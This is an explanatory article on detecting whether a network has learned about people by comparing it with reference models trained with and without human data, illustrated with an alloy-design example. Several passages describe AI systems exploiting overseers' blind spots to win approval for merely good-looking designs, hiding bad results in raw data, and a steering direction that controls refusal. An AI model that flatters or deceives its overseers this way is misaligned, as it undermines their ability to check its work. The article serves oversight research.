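# Comparing a neural network with reference models trained with and without human data, to detect what it has learned about people

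## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to find out?

Comparison with reference models is a proposed way to find out whether a neural network has learned about people. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which are set during training through many small corrections on examples, called the training data. Because nobody writes the network's knowledge in by hand, a developer who builds one for a narrow purpose cannot look up what else it has learned. Under the proposal, the developer would train two more networks, one with data about human beings and one without, and check which one the original network resembles internally.

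Suppose a network designs materials. An engineer enters the properties she wants, such as a light alloy that stays strong at 600 °C, and the network returns a composition and a recipe. It learned from measurements and simulations, and perhaps also from chemists who marked earlier proposals as promising or not. It must represent something about atoms and bonds, or its alloys would fail when tested. It may or may not also represent the chemists. If training rewards the network when chemists approve, better alloys will raise the reward, but so will alloys that only look better to a chemist because they have familiar elements, tidy proportions or a reassuring written justification. Someone reading the designs may not be able to tell whether the alloys are better or only look better.

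### Why anyone would want a network without a model of people

The case for worrying about this comes mostly from *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in 2019 by the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They use "human model" to mean any learned model of what people prefer or approve of, or of how people think and behave. They had very general and powerful systems in mind, but their reasoning also applies to the alloy designer.

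Their chief argument is about audits. In their example, developers want an AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. They try it on made-up city data and get sensible designs, with supporting metrics and arguments. The developers can observe only that a design looks good, but to decide whether to trust the system with the real city, they need the probability that a design is good given that it looks good. Some invented numbers show how much this probability can vary. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good and every good design looks good. If 10% of bad designs look good, then a good-looking design is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system knows its judges well enough that 80% of bad designs look good, the probability drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. The judges are no worse than before, but their approval is weaker evidence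 because the system's output now depends on the same human judgement that is supposed to check it.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They also concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who discard odd designs and debug the system until the oddness stops are selecting for designs that get past them. But that selection happens once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can search for pleasing answers every time it runs.

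Their other main argument is that modelling people is close to manipulating them. To exploit an overseer's blind spots, a system needs to know what mistakes she tends to make, and a good psychological model provides that knowledge. Such knowledge also makes ordinary bugs more dangerous. OpenAI saw a small example while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write only the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to rate lowest. A bug in a system that knew nothing about human preferences would more likely have produced garbage.

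A later refinement of the argument defines closeness by how hard it is for an overseer to tell two kinds of computation apart. With enough work on tools, she might be able to distinguish computation about physics from computation about people, but distinguishing harmless from manipulative computation about people looks much harder. So if she wants a boundary she can enforce, she should draw it around all modelling of people, harmless or not.

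A serious objection is that a developer who keeps human models out of a system also gives up human oversight of its thinking. Feedback on results can stay fairly independent of people, since a test can show whether an alloy holds at 600 °C. But a supervisor who marks one line of reasoning as sensible and another as suspicious reveals a good deal about herself, and the network will learn some of it. If the developer withholds that feedback, the network may get its results by methods that nobody guided and nobody understands, which is a separate safety risk. Excluding human models also makes the system less useful, because human preferences carry much of the information about what it ought to do, though this matters less in physics or engineering than in sales or marketing.

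The weight the reply deserves depends on how well one expects oversight to work. Excluding human models gives up a lot if people will learn to supervise a network's reasoning, but otherwise it gives up little and provides a boundary that might hold.

A developer who tries to exclude information about people may not succeed. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that "even seemingly 'independent' tasks leak at least a little information" about their human origins, including abstract puzzles, which carry information about their designers. In the alloy case, the list of desired properties shows that somebody wants light, strong things that survive heat. The measurements also contain information about people, who chose which compounds were worth measuring. Since the data contains some information about people, the useful questions are how much of it the network kept and what kind.

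A 2020 proposal known as STEM AI would train a powerful model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internals, to make sure that it isn't reasoning about anything outside those subjects. A developer following this plan would need to check for human modelling as well as restrict the training data, and comparison with reference models is one candidate for that check. The comparison would also help quantify a conjecture by Kumar and Garrabrant, who think an AI raised in a computer-generated virtual world is significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

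### What researchers can read inside a network

Behavioural tests can confirm that a network has a capability, but they cannot verify that it lacks one, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. A materials network that never flatters a chemist in a thousand trials might do so in the next one. This is why the proposal looks at the network's internals as well as its behaviour.

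A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The small version of GPT-2 has twelve layers, and each produces 768 numbers for every word or word fragment it processes, so each layer represents each fragment as a point in a 768-dimensional space.

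Most of the 768 numbers don't stand for a single thing. One number often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have turned to directions in the space. If **h** is the activation and **v** a direction, the product **h**·**v** measures how far the activation extends along **v**. When that value is large for inputs with some interpretable property, and small otherwise, the direction is a feature. The alloy designer might have a feature for "contains a toxic element". Barez and colleagues include curved structures as well as straight directions, but they also require a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour connected with the concept.

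The simplest way to look for features is with a linear probe. Researchers collect activations for inputs that do and don't have a property, then fit a formula such as *p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*). Here **h** is the vector of activations, **w** and *b* are fitted to the data, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. If the formula works on inputs that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about the property, though the network may not use it. A probe also needs labelled examples, so researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for.

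A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of directions **d**ᵢ and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

**h** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ, with most of the *f*ᵢ equal to zero.

Training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of too many entries. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to name it. This can produce thousands of candidate features, but Barez and colleagues caution that many may be illusory or play no causal part in what the network does.

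Steering tests whether a direction affects the network's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, replacing **h** with **h** + α**v**, and then runs the rest of the network. In language models, researchers have found a single direction that can make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Such a result shows only that the direction is one way to control refusal, and there may be others that nobody has found.

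All of these tools can examine one network on its own, but the proposal adds reference models because "a model of people" is hard to label. It might be a feature for what chemists approve of, a sense of how long a tired reader keeps reading, or something that no one has a word for. A researcher can't write a probe for a property she hasn't thought of, and she may not recognise it in a list of ten thousand dictionary entries. With reference models, she doesn't have to say in advance what human knowledge looks like inside a network, since one reference contains some and the other, ideally, doesn't. But the reference trained with human data also contains everything else that came in with that data.

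### Three models and four outcomes

The candidate model is the network under examination. The human-data reference is a network trained on data that include human-related material. The no-human reference has the same design and training, except that the developer removes that material from its data. For the alloy designer, both references would learn from the same measurements and simulations, and the human-data reference would also get laboratory notebooks, referees' comments and chemists' verdicts on earlier proposals. A careful developer would add a random-removal reference, trained after removing the same amount of randomly chosen material instead, because losing any data can change a network.

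She then runs all the models on one probe set, a fixed collection of inputs, and records the activations layer by layer. She can't compare these number by number, because each training run produces its own axes, so the 300th number in one network has no particular relation to the 300th in another. She needs a method that doesn't depend on the axes, such as a similarity score or a crosscoder. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a similarity score from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. A crosscoder is a dictionary that several models share, from which she can list the features that only one of them has. Such comparisons are called model diffing. Much of the earlier work compared a model with a further-trained version of itself, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the technique to models with different architectures, which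 matters here because a developer often can't rebuild the candidate's exact design.

A similarity score *s* is computed for each pair of networks: *s*(candidate, human-data), *s*(candidate, no-human) and *s*(human-data, no-human). The natural baseline for judging whether two networks resemble each other is the score between networks that share their data and design and differ only in their random starting point. There are then four possible outcomes.

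If the candidate resembles the reference model trained with human data but not the one trained without it, this suggests that the candidate contains structure that human data produce and materials data alone do not. That structure may not concern people, however. If the human data were text and the candidate was also trained on text, the resemblance could come entirely from what both models learned about English.

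If the network resembles only the no-human reference, the developer has the result she was probably hoping for, and the designs seem to come from a system that doesn't know its audience. How much this should reassure her depends on how small a model of people the comparison could have detected. A similarity score sums over everything the network represents at a layer, so if the network mostly represents metallurgy, a compact model of what chemists like could hardly change the score.

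The candidate may also resemble both references, in which case the comparison gives little evidence of whether it has learned about people. The third number, *s*(human-data, no-human), then helps explain the result by showing how similar the references are to each other. If they are as similar as two runs on the same data, the comparison could not have detected anything. This could easily happen if the probe set contained only crystal structures, which might never activate whatever the human-data reference learned about chemists. If the references do differ, the candidate most likely resembles both because all three share a large body of physics.

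A candidate that resembles neither reference may still have a model of people, in a different form from the one in the human-data reference. It may also differ from both references because it is much larger or was trained by a different method. Of the possible outcomes, this one is the most likely to be misreported, as "no sign of a human model". The sensible response is to build better references and run the comparison again.

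### How much of this anyone has run

No published experiment seems to have applied this procedure to a candidate and both references. In the closest one, *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 language models of the GPT-2-small design, five on simple English stories and five on each of four kinds of computer code (Python, C, assembly and machine code). All 25 shared a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments) and a training recipe, and the models within each group of five differed mainly in their random seed. He tested whether training on code can make a model's activations as useful as training on English does for predicting human brain responses to language. Code training fell short on two of four benchmarks, and he found no reliable difference between English and code on the other two.

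In a side measurement, Parra ran the models on the same English sentences and computed CKA between them. Over the last eight of the twelve layers, the CKA between English-trained models was 0.90. Between English-trained and code-trained models it was 0.39 lower, or roughly 0.5. In the first layer the gap was only 0.06. The proposal requires that a change of training data can alter a network's internals by much more than a change of seed does, and this result shows that it can, at least when the change is as drastic as swapping stories for code.

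The experiment has no candidate, though, and none of its models could serve as a no-human reference, because people wrote the code. The Python files also kept their human-chosen names and text strings, and about 6% of the C functions still had English comments. The number of passes over the data also varied, from 6.8 for Python to about a third for assembly, so the corpus was not the only difference. The Python and C models agreed with each other at 0.50, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 among models trained on the same language. By this measure, two kinds of human-written code were about as far apart as English stories and code. A developer who saw a gap of that size between her candidate and a no-human reference could not conclude from the size alone that human data caused it.

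## How does modelling humans differ from modelling agents in general?

Even if a developer establishes that human data caused the difference between her two reference models, she still won't know what that data taught the network. Laboratory notebooks and referees' comments describe agents pursuing goals, record habits peculiar to humans, and contain traces of their individual authors. A network can learn any one of these without learning the other two.

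General agent modelling means representing anything that has goals and information and acts on them, human or not. A network is modelling an agent if it predicts that a warehouse robot will look for a pallet where it last scanned it, even though the pallet has since moved. Human-specific structure represents what distinguishes people from other agents. A network has some of this structure if it predicts that a chemist will prefer "keeps 95% of its strength at 600 °C" to "loses 5% of its strength at 600 °C", although the two are equivalent. A trace of human authorship is a statistical pattern that exists in data because people chose, measured or wrote them. If a database holds ten thousand steels but only forty rhenium alloys, because rhenium is expensive, a network trained on it will probably be more accurate on steels. Human budgets caused that difference in accuracy, but the network can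 show it without representing anyone's budget.

Kumar and Garrabrant's safety arguments are mostly about human-specific structure, because a system has to represent a chemist's particular blind spots to exploit them. General agent modelling is less worrying but not harmless. A network that represents its overseer only as something that sees the summary page and not the raw data has enough information to hide a bad result in the raw data, even if it doesn't model human psychology. Traces of human authorship don't, on their own, enable a network to flatter or deceive anyone. They matter here mainly because they can make a harmless network look as if it had learned about people.

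### Learning about agents without data from people

Psychologists call the ability to represent what others want, believe and intend "theory of mind". *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network can learn something like it from artificial agents alone. The network, ToMnet, learned to predict what agents would do next from records of them moving through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiments, each agent earned a reward for reaching a marked square and another for then reaching its favourite of four coloured objects. ToMnet's input included the whole maze and every move, but not what an agent was rewarded for or how far it could see.

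ToMnet has three parts. A character net condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, and a mental net condenses what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction net takes both summaries and the current state of the maze, and gives a probability for each of five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put).

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents of three kinds. Some were blind, some saw a 5-by-5 window but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. They then tested it on 120 new agents. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that ToMnet gave to the agent's actual move, so lower is better. The score was 1.12 without the character and mental nets, 0.86 with only the character net, 0.98 with only the mental net, and 0.73 with both. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability on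 the right move rose from about 0.33 with neither net to 0.48 with both, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. Shuffling both nets' summaries between agents raised the score to 2.02, which is worse than guessing, so ToMnet was using information specific to each agent.

The best-known part of the work is a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand false beliefs. Someone leaves an object in one place, another person moves it while she is away, and the child has to say where the first person thinks it is. In the maze, an agent saw its favourite object and then walked away to the marked square, where its arrival sometimes triggered a swap of the objects' positions. An agent that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back towards the old location, while a swap out of its sight didn't change its next move. ToMnet, which was given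 information about every swap, predicted both patterns. But its predictions didn't change sharply enough at the limit of the agent's sight, so it overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

ToMnet made qualitatively the same predictions when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it only on episodes without swaps. They concluded that an understanding of false beliefs can arise just from watching competent agents with a partial view of their world. A more modest reading is that ToMnet learned how agents respond to nearby squares and applied that rule to swaps. The choice between these readings matters little for a comparison of reference models, because under either one a network trained without human data ends up with structure that a researcher might label "what the other one knows".

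ToMnet also learned the quirks of the agents it had watched. In a simpler experiment, versions trained on one population of randomly acting agents predicted that population better than others. In the main experiments, ToMnet sorted the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored mazes by keeping to the left-hand wall and one that kept to the right. Human-specific structure would be the same sort of thing, but learned from a population of people.

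This applies only partly to an alloy designer. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet only to predict agents, so their result shows that a network can learn to model agents without human data, but leaves open whether a network trained for another job would do so.

In a later experiment, *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) used stories instead of mazes. They trained language models from scratch on Sally-Anne stories generated by a program. The main model had about 370 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The twelve settings varied the number of characters, the interactions between them and the number of containers, and each had between 1.0 and 1.3 million training examples. All the training questions were first-order, such as where Oliver thinks the object is. Wang and Wang then asked second-order questions,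 such as where Oliver thinks Jack thinks it is, and third-order questions, which named three characters.

The models answered first-order questions almost perfectly. With three containers, where guessing gives 33%, they got between 56% and 79% of second-order questions right and between 46% and 69% of third-order ones. With four containers, where guessing gives 25%, they got between about 56% and 77% of second-order questions right. The effect persisted in models as small as 80 million parameters, and at around a billion parameters accuracy on both kinds of question levelled off above 80%.

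Wang and Wang read this as spontaneous generalisation to nested beliefs, but a network could beat guessing without representing nested beliefs. By their answer rule, Oliver knows what Jack believes if Oliver was still in the room when Jack left, and otherwise he assumes that Jack agrees with him. A network could therefore ignore Jack, report Oliver's own belief, and often be right. The smallest setting with three containers has four characters, and in four of the twelve ordered pairs the first character was still there when the second left. If the questions pick names at random, this shortcut would score 8/12 + (4/12 × 1/3), or about 78%, and the network scored 78.7%. In the hardest setting with three containers, the shortcut would score 80%, and the network scored 56%. So the second-order results don't establish that the network represents one character's beliefs about another's.

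The first-order result still shows a language model learning to track who believes what from machine-generated stories. Researchers wrote the sentence templates and gave the characters human names, so the stories are a small example of data that supports agent modelling and carries traces of human authorship, but contains no recorded human behaviour.

### What is specifically human

Researchers can define human-specific structure by the ways in which people systematically depart from rational choice. A common model of an imperfect but unbiased agent gives each action *a* a probability that rises with its value to the agent:

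P(*a*) = exp(β*V*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*a*′)).

Here *V*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, the sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. This agent's errors are random, whereas human errors are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention loss aversion, overconfidence and the planning fallacy, among others. They also describe an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. No value of β produces this effect unless *V* depends on the digits. A network that predicts the effect has learned something that a model of noisy but sensible agents would miss.

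Artificial agents also have systematic faults. Some of the agents in the ToMnet experiments, for example, were slow to react when an object changed place in front of them. The definition should therefore count a departure as human-specific only if people show it and other agents mostly don't.

Centaur is the best-known large-scale attempt to fit a network to human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did, and it generalised to new cover stories and modified tasks. Its activations also became more similar to human brain activity. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur fails to predict non-human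 behaviour. This is consistent with it having learned about people in particular, but any network whose extra training contained only human choices would be expected to fail in the same way.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur captures the thinking behind people's choices. Choices in an experiment depend on previous choices, for instance when people keep pressing the same button. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. In that reanalysis, Centaur beat specialised cognitive models even when the task was left out of the input, and on other tasks it did worse than those models once the choice history was removed. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Ding and Liu tested for shortcuts by removing the instructions, removing all the context, or replacing the instructions with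 misleading ones. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought their work had shifted the burden of proof, but added that it covered only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with its context intact.

Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly objects that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

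The two-step task shows how a network can match human errors without sharing their cause. A participant makes two choices in a row for a reward. She can repeat whatever was rewarded last time, or plan using what she has learned about where each first choice leads. Most people do some of both, in a mixture that varies from person to person. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) finds that Centaur reproduces this variation, including the suboptimal part, but argues that the match is based on similar outputs and that Centaur departs significantly from the constraints in theories of how people learn. Its predictions are also fairly imprecise. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on human choices in this task was 0.51, which (with natural logarithms) corresponds to a probability of about 0.60 on the option the person took, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip.

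These criticisms matter less for detecting human-specific structure than for psychology. A developer who worries about flattery has reason to worry about a network that predicts a chemist's approval through shallow patterns, since those patterns may be enough to get a bad alloy approved. But a tendency to repeat the last choice isn't unique to people, because a very simple program can have it too. Centaur and the model it came from also can't serve as a pair of references with and without human data, because the original model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, as heise online reported in *Study: AI model "Centaur" predicts human behavior*.

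### Goals and biases can trade places

To call a choice irrational, we have to assume a goal that it fails to serve. A chemist who turns down the better alloy may be biased against unfamiliar elements, or she may want to keep her usual supplier. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observing people's behaviour can settle which explanation is right.

They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents her goals by scoring each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her skill, errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, the policy π, and a pair fits if *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any goals.

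Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they show that some absurd pairs are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function gives the person's policy π, and a few more lines of code can turn π into an absurd pair that also fits. One such pair combines the planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. In another, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, which implies that the person never makes a mistake.

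Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't reveal whether a person wants an outcome or its opposite. Suppose a planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into behaviour, and define −*p* as the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. Then (−*p*, −*R*) gives exactly the same behaviour as (*p*, *R*) and takes a program of about the same length. One pair describes a chemist who wants strong alloys and is good at choosing them, and the other describes a chemist who wants weak alloys and always chooses strong ones by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people easily pick the first description because they share assumptions about what humans want, which observation alone doesn't supply. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they can't prove it because "sensible" has no formal definition.

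All of this concerns behaviour, so it doesn't rule out evidence from inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She might want to win, and be running a program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win. Or she might want Bob to win, and be running one that estimates her chances from his manner and calls if she will probably lose. She calls in both cases, but someone who read her program could tell which one it was, if its variables mean what their names suggest.

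Comparing networks, though, involves examining the internals of a network that learned from Alice, rather than those of Alice herself. That network could predict her equally well whether it divided her behaviour into goals and biases correctly, in reverse, or not at all. A feature that researchers label "loss aversion" shows how the network organises its predictions, but it can't show whether people who avoid losses are making a mistake or getting what they want.

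The proposal can work without separating a person's goals from her errors. A system that flatters a chemist has to predict which designs she will approve. That is a fact about her policy, so the system can predict it, and a researcher can look for the prediction, without making this separation. The separation is needed to judge whether a system is manipulating someone. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's preferences as putting her in a situation where her behaviour serves her own reward function badly, so applying their definition requires deciding what that reward function is.

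### Good answers without a coherent model

A network that answers social questions correctly may still lack a general model of agents. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on two tasks with the same logical structure. In the first, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and he likes or dislikes apples and oranges. In the second, he is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. He has beliefs about their genres, and he likes or dislikes action and romance. Each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents in one task has a counterpart in the other.

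In both tasks, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that combines beliefs, desires and costs. If GPT-4o had applied one model of agents to both tasks, its answers in the two tasks should also have matched closely, but the correlation between its predicted actions was only 0.48. When Muchovej and colleagues asked it to infer the mental state behind a given action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.39 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.18 for desires alone.

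Waiting 85 minutes arguably isn't equivalent to walking 50 steps, so even a perfectly coherent observer might answer differently. A further test avoids this problem by staying within one task. Muchovej and colleagues took the mental states that GPT-4o had inferred from an action and checked whether it would predict the same action from them. It often didn't, even though several different mental states would have counted as correct. The evidence comes from one version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so it can't be carried over to current systems. But it does show that a network trained on a great deal of human text can give plausible answers about people by using a collection of separate heuristics.

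A researcher's probe set therefore needs scenes that differ on the surface but share their logic, like the fruit and the films. If all her scenes involve boxes and baskets, a feature that seems to represent belief may represent something about containers. The lack of a coherent model shouldn't reassure her either, since a few separate habits that happen to work on chemists could be enough to win their approval.

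### Two descriptions of the same gamble

Two offers illustrate what could separate general agent modelling from human-specific structure. In the first, a person starts with nothing and may take £50 or toss a coin for £100 or nothing. In the second, she starts with £100 and may give back £50 or toss a coin, giving back everything on heads and nothing on tails. Both offers give her the same choice between £50 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. They differ only in that the second describes the outcomes as losses.

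Suppose an agent values its final amount of money at the square root of that amount. The certain £50 is worth √50, or about 7.1, and the coin toss is worth half of √100, or 5, so the agent takes the certain money under either description.

In a simple model of a person, she judges each outcome as a gain or loss from where she started and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. A gain of *x* is worth √*x* and a loss of *x* is worth −2√*x*. In the first offer, the certain £50 is worth about 7.1 to her and the alternative is worth 5, so she takes the £50. In the second, the certain loss is worth about −14.1 and the coin toss is worth −10, so she tosses the coin. The numbers are invented, but psychologists have long reported this kind of reversal in real people.

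The description should affect a feature that represents how people feel about the options, but not one that represents how much money each option leaves the chooser, since the money is the same. But almost any network that reads text will respond to a phrase like "give back", whether or not it has learned about people. So the researcher should also vary the chooser, presenting both offers once to a woman called Maria and once to a program that values only its final balance. If the network has human-specific structure, the description should have a larger effect when Maria is choosing.

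### A reference trained on non-human agents

Comparing only a human-data reference with a no-human reference can confuse learning about people with learning about agents in general. When the developer removes the notebooks and the chemists' verdicts, she may be removing every agent in the data. The two references could then differ simply because the human-data one has learned that some things have goals. To control for this, she can train another reference in which records of non-human agents replace the human material. For the alloy designer, these could be verdicts from automated reviewers that have different goals, see only part of each report and make mistakes. If this reference differs from the no-human one, general agent modelling is a likely reason. Any difference between it and the human-data reference is more likely to come from something about people.

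She can use the two offers to make the second comparison more precise. The framing effect, *E*, is how far a network's activations move when only the description changes, divided by how far they typically move between two unrelated inputs. She calculates this ratio within each network, so she doesn't have to match one network's axes to another's. The table gives invented values.

| | Maria chooses | Program chooses | Difference |
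|---|---|---|---|
| Human-data reference | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Non-human-agent reference | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The quantity of interest is a double difference, human minus non-human choosers in one reference, minus the same in the other:

*D* = (0.40 − 0.15) − (0.14 − 0.12) = 0.23.

Subtracting across each row removes the response to the wording that doesn't depend on who is choosing. Subtracting one row from the other removes the effect of anything in Maria's version of the text that would influence any network, such as the presence of a name. What remains is a sensitivity to framing that appears only for human choosers and only after training on human data.

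This works properly only if the effects are additive, which they may not be. The non-human-agent reference was trained on almost no descriptions of people, so it may respond weakly to every change in a sentence about Maria. *D* would then be positive because of this unfamiliarity. The developer can check by making a change that shouldn't matter to Maria or to the program, such as listing the two options in the opposite order. If that produces a similar *D*, the original *D* is weak evidence about framing.

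The human-data reference can mislead her in the other direction. If its training data included no programs that make choices, it may treat the program as a person. Its framing effect for the program could then be 0.38 instead of 0.15, and *D* would fall to zero even though the network had learned a good deal about people. It is safer to train both references on the records of non-human agents, then add the human records to one and an equal amount of further non-human records to the other.

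The researcher's choice of non-human agents also affects which traits look specific to humans. If the agents are all perfect optimisers, forgetting and short-sightedness will look human-specific, even though artificial agents can have similar limits. Some of ToMnet's agents, for example, had no memory and saw only a few squares. If the agents are language models trained on human text, they may have picked up human biases, and subtracting those biases would remove part of what the researcher is looking for. A mixed population of limited and fallible agents that learned without human data would be better. Comparing records of humans with records of non-human agents cancels out traces of human authorship only if both sets contain them to a similar degree, and people may have shaped a chemist's notebook far more than a program's log.

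The candidate's result can then be added as its own row. A difference of 0.20 between human and non-human choosers would put it close to the reference trained with human data, and a difference of 0.03 would put it close to the reference trained without it. The developer of an alloy-designing network that reads and writes reports could run a version of this test, with "keeps 95%" and "loses 5%" as the two descriptions and a chemist or an automated reviewer as the reader. If the network takes in only compositions and temperatures, the developer would need two inputs that are equivalent for the metal but different for a person, and such a pair may not exist.

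## How is a reference model without human data built?

All of these comparisons need a no-human reference, which the developer has to train from scratch. She can't just delete what a finished network has learned about people, because current deletion methods mostly suppress knowledge, and further training can quickly bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the training data. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They didn't filter out text about people, so none of their models is a no-human reference, but a developer could build one by following much the same steps.

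### From a category to a matched pair

The developer first has to decide what counts as human-related. O'Brien and colleagues could start from the 24,453 papers on hazardous biology and 66,360 on biology in general that came with an existing benchmark. The alloy developer would probably have to label her own examples, and some are hard to classify. A notebook entry such as "Sample 14 cracked at 580 °C, which annoyed Priya" contains both a measurement and a person. The price of rhenium is also hard to classify, because it is a number that depends on what people want.

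One way to settle such cases is to decide what to remove based on what the tests will cover. When Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from their training data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they counted virology and human physiology as medicine but not psychiatry or public health, mostly because of the content of the medical exams they planned to use. The alloy developer is worried about flattery, so she could remove whatever would help a network predict a chemist's approval, and keep the measurements.

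The next step is to build a filter. O'Brien and colleagues built one to remove hazardous documents. They had a language model extract technical terms from hazardous papers to make a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, a smaller network trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The blocklist takes little compute and cleared about 92% of the web documents, so the classifier had to process only the rest. In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. The strictest version of the filter dropped everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents. The most lenient version relied on the classifier and dropped 0.94%.

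The same pipeline would work less well for people. Words like "she", "want" and "decide" appear almost everywhere, so a blocklist would clear very few documents and the classifier would have to read nearly everything. That is still practical, since the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computation used in a training run. The harder problem is how widely the knowledge is spread. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but poorly for tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of people probably includes both kinds. A filter can remove the fact that a certain referee distrusts rhenium if only a dozen documents mention it, but the fact that people hate losing things is harder to remove because hints of it appear in much of what people write.

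The developer then has to replace the removed text, or the no-human reference will have had less training. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 500 billion tokens (fragments of text) from the web, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and worked questions. In one version, they filled the gaps in the second stage with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. They also gave the filtered models slightly more than one pass through their data, so that every model was trained on 550 billion tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, the strictest filter left about 458 billion of the 500 billion web tokens, and the model needed about 1.09 passes through them. If human-related material made up 90% of a corpus, the model would need ten passes through the rest, and a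 network learns less from each repetition.

Both references should have the same architecture, number of training tokens and training settings, as they did in *Deep Ignorance*. A careful developer would also use the same random seed and data order for both. Deleting a document moves every later document forward, but she can avoid this by putting a replacement of the same length in its place. The shared documents then appear at the same points in both training runs. She still needs several pairs with different seeds to provide a baseline.

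Finally, she has to check what the filtered model still knows. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, after discarding 405 that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. The unfiltered model got 43% of the remaining questions right and the strictly filtered one got 35%; guessing would give 25%. When the models had to rate each answer separately instead of choosing from a list, the scores were 36% and 24%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 45% and the strictly filtered one 43%.

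A test of what a network knows about people would be hard to interpret, because a no-human reference might fail if it can't parse the question, or pass if it has a general model of agents. The test itself might also give the reference some of the knowledge it is supposed to lack, for example if the probe set includes an explanation of what chemists like. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

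### Dropping, blanking and masking

The simplest way to withhold text is to drop whole documents, but this discards a lot of harmless text and misses unwanted fragments in the documents that remain. When Rathi and Radford ran a classifier over educational web pages, about 77% of the documents had at least some medical tokens. A separate classifier that judged whole documents marked 18% of them as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical.

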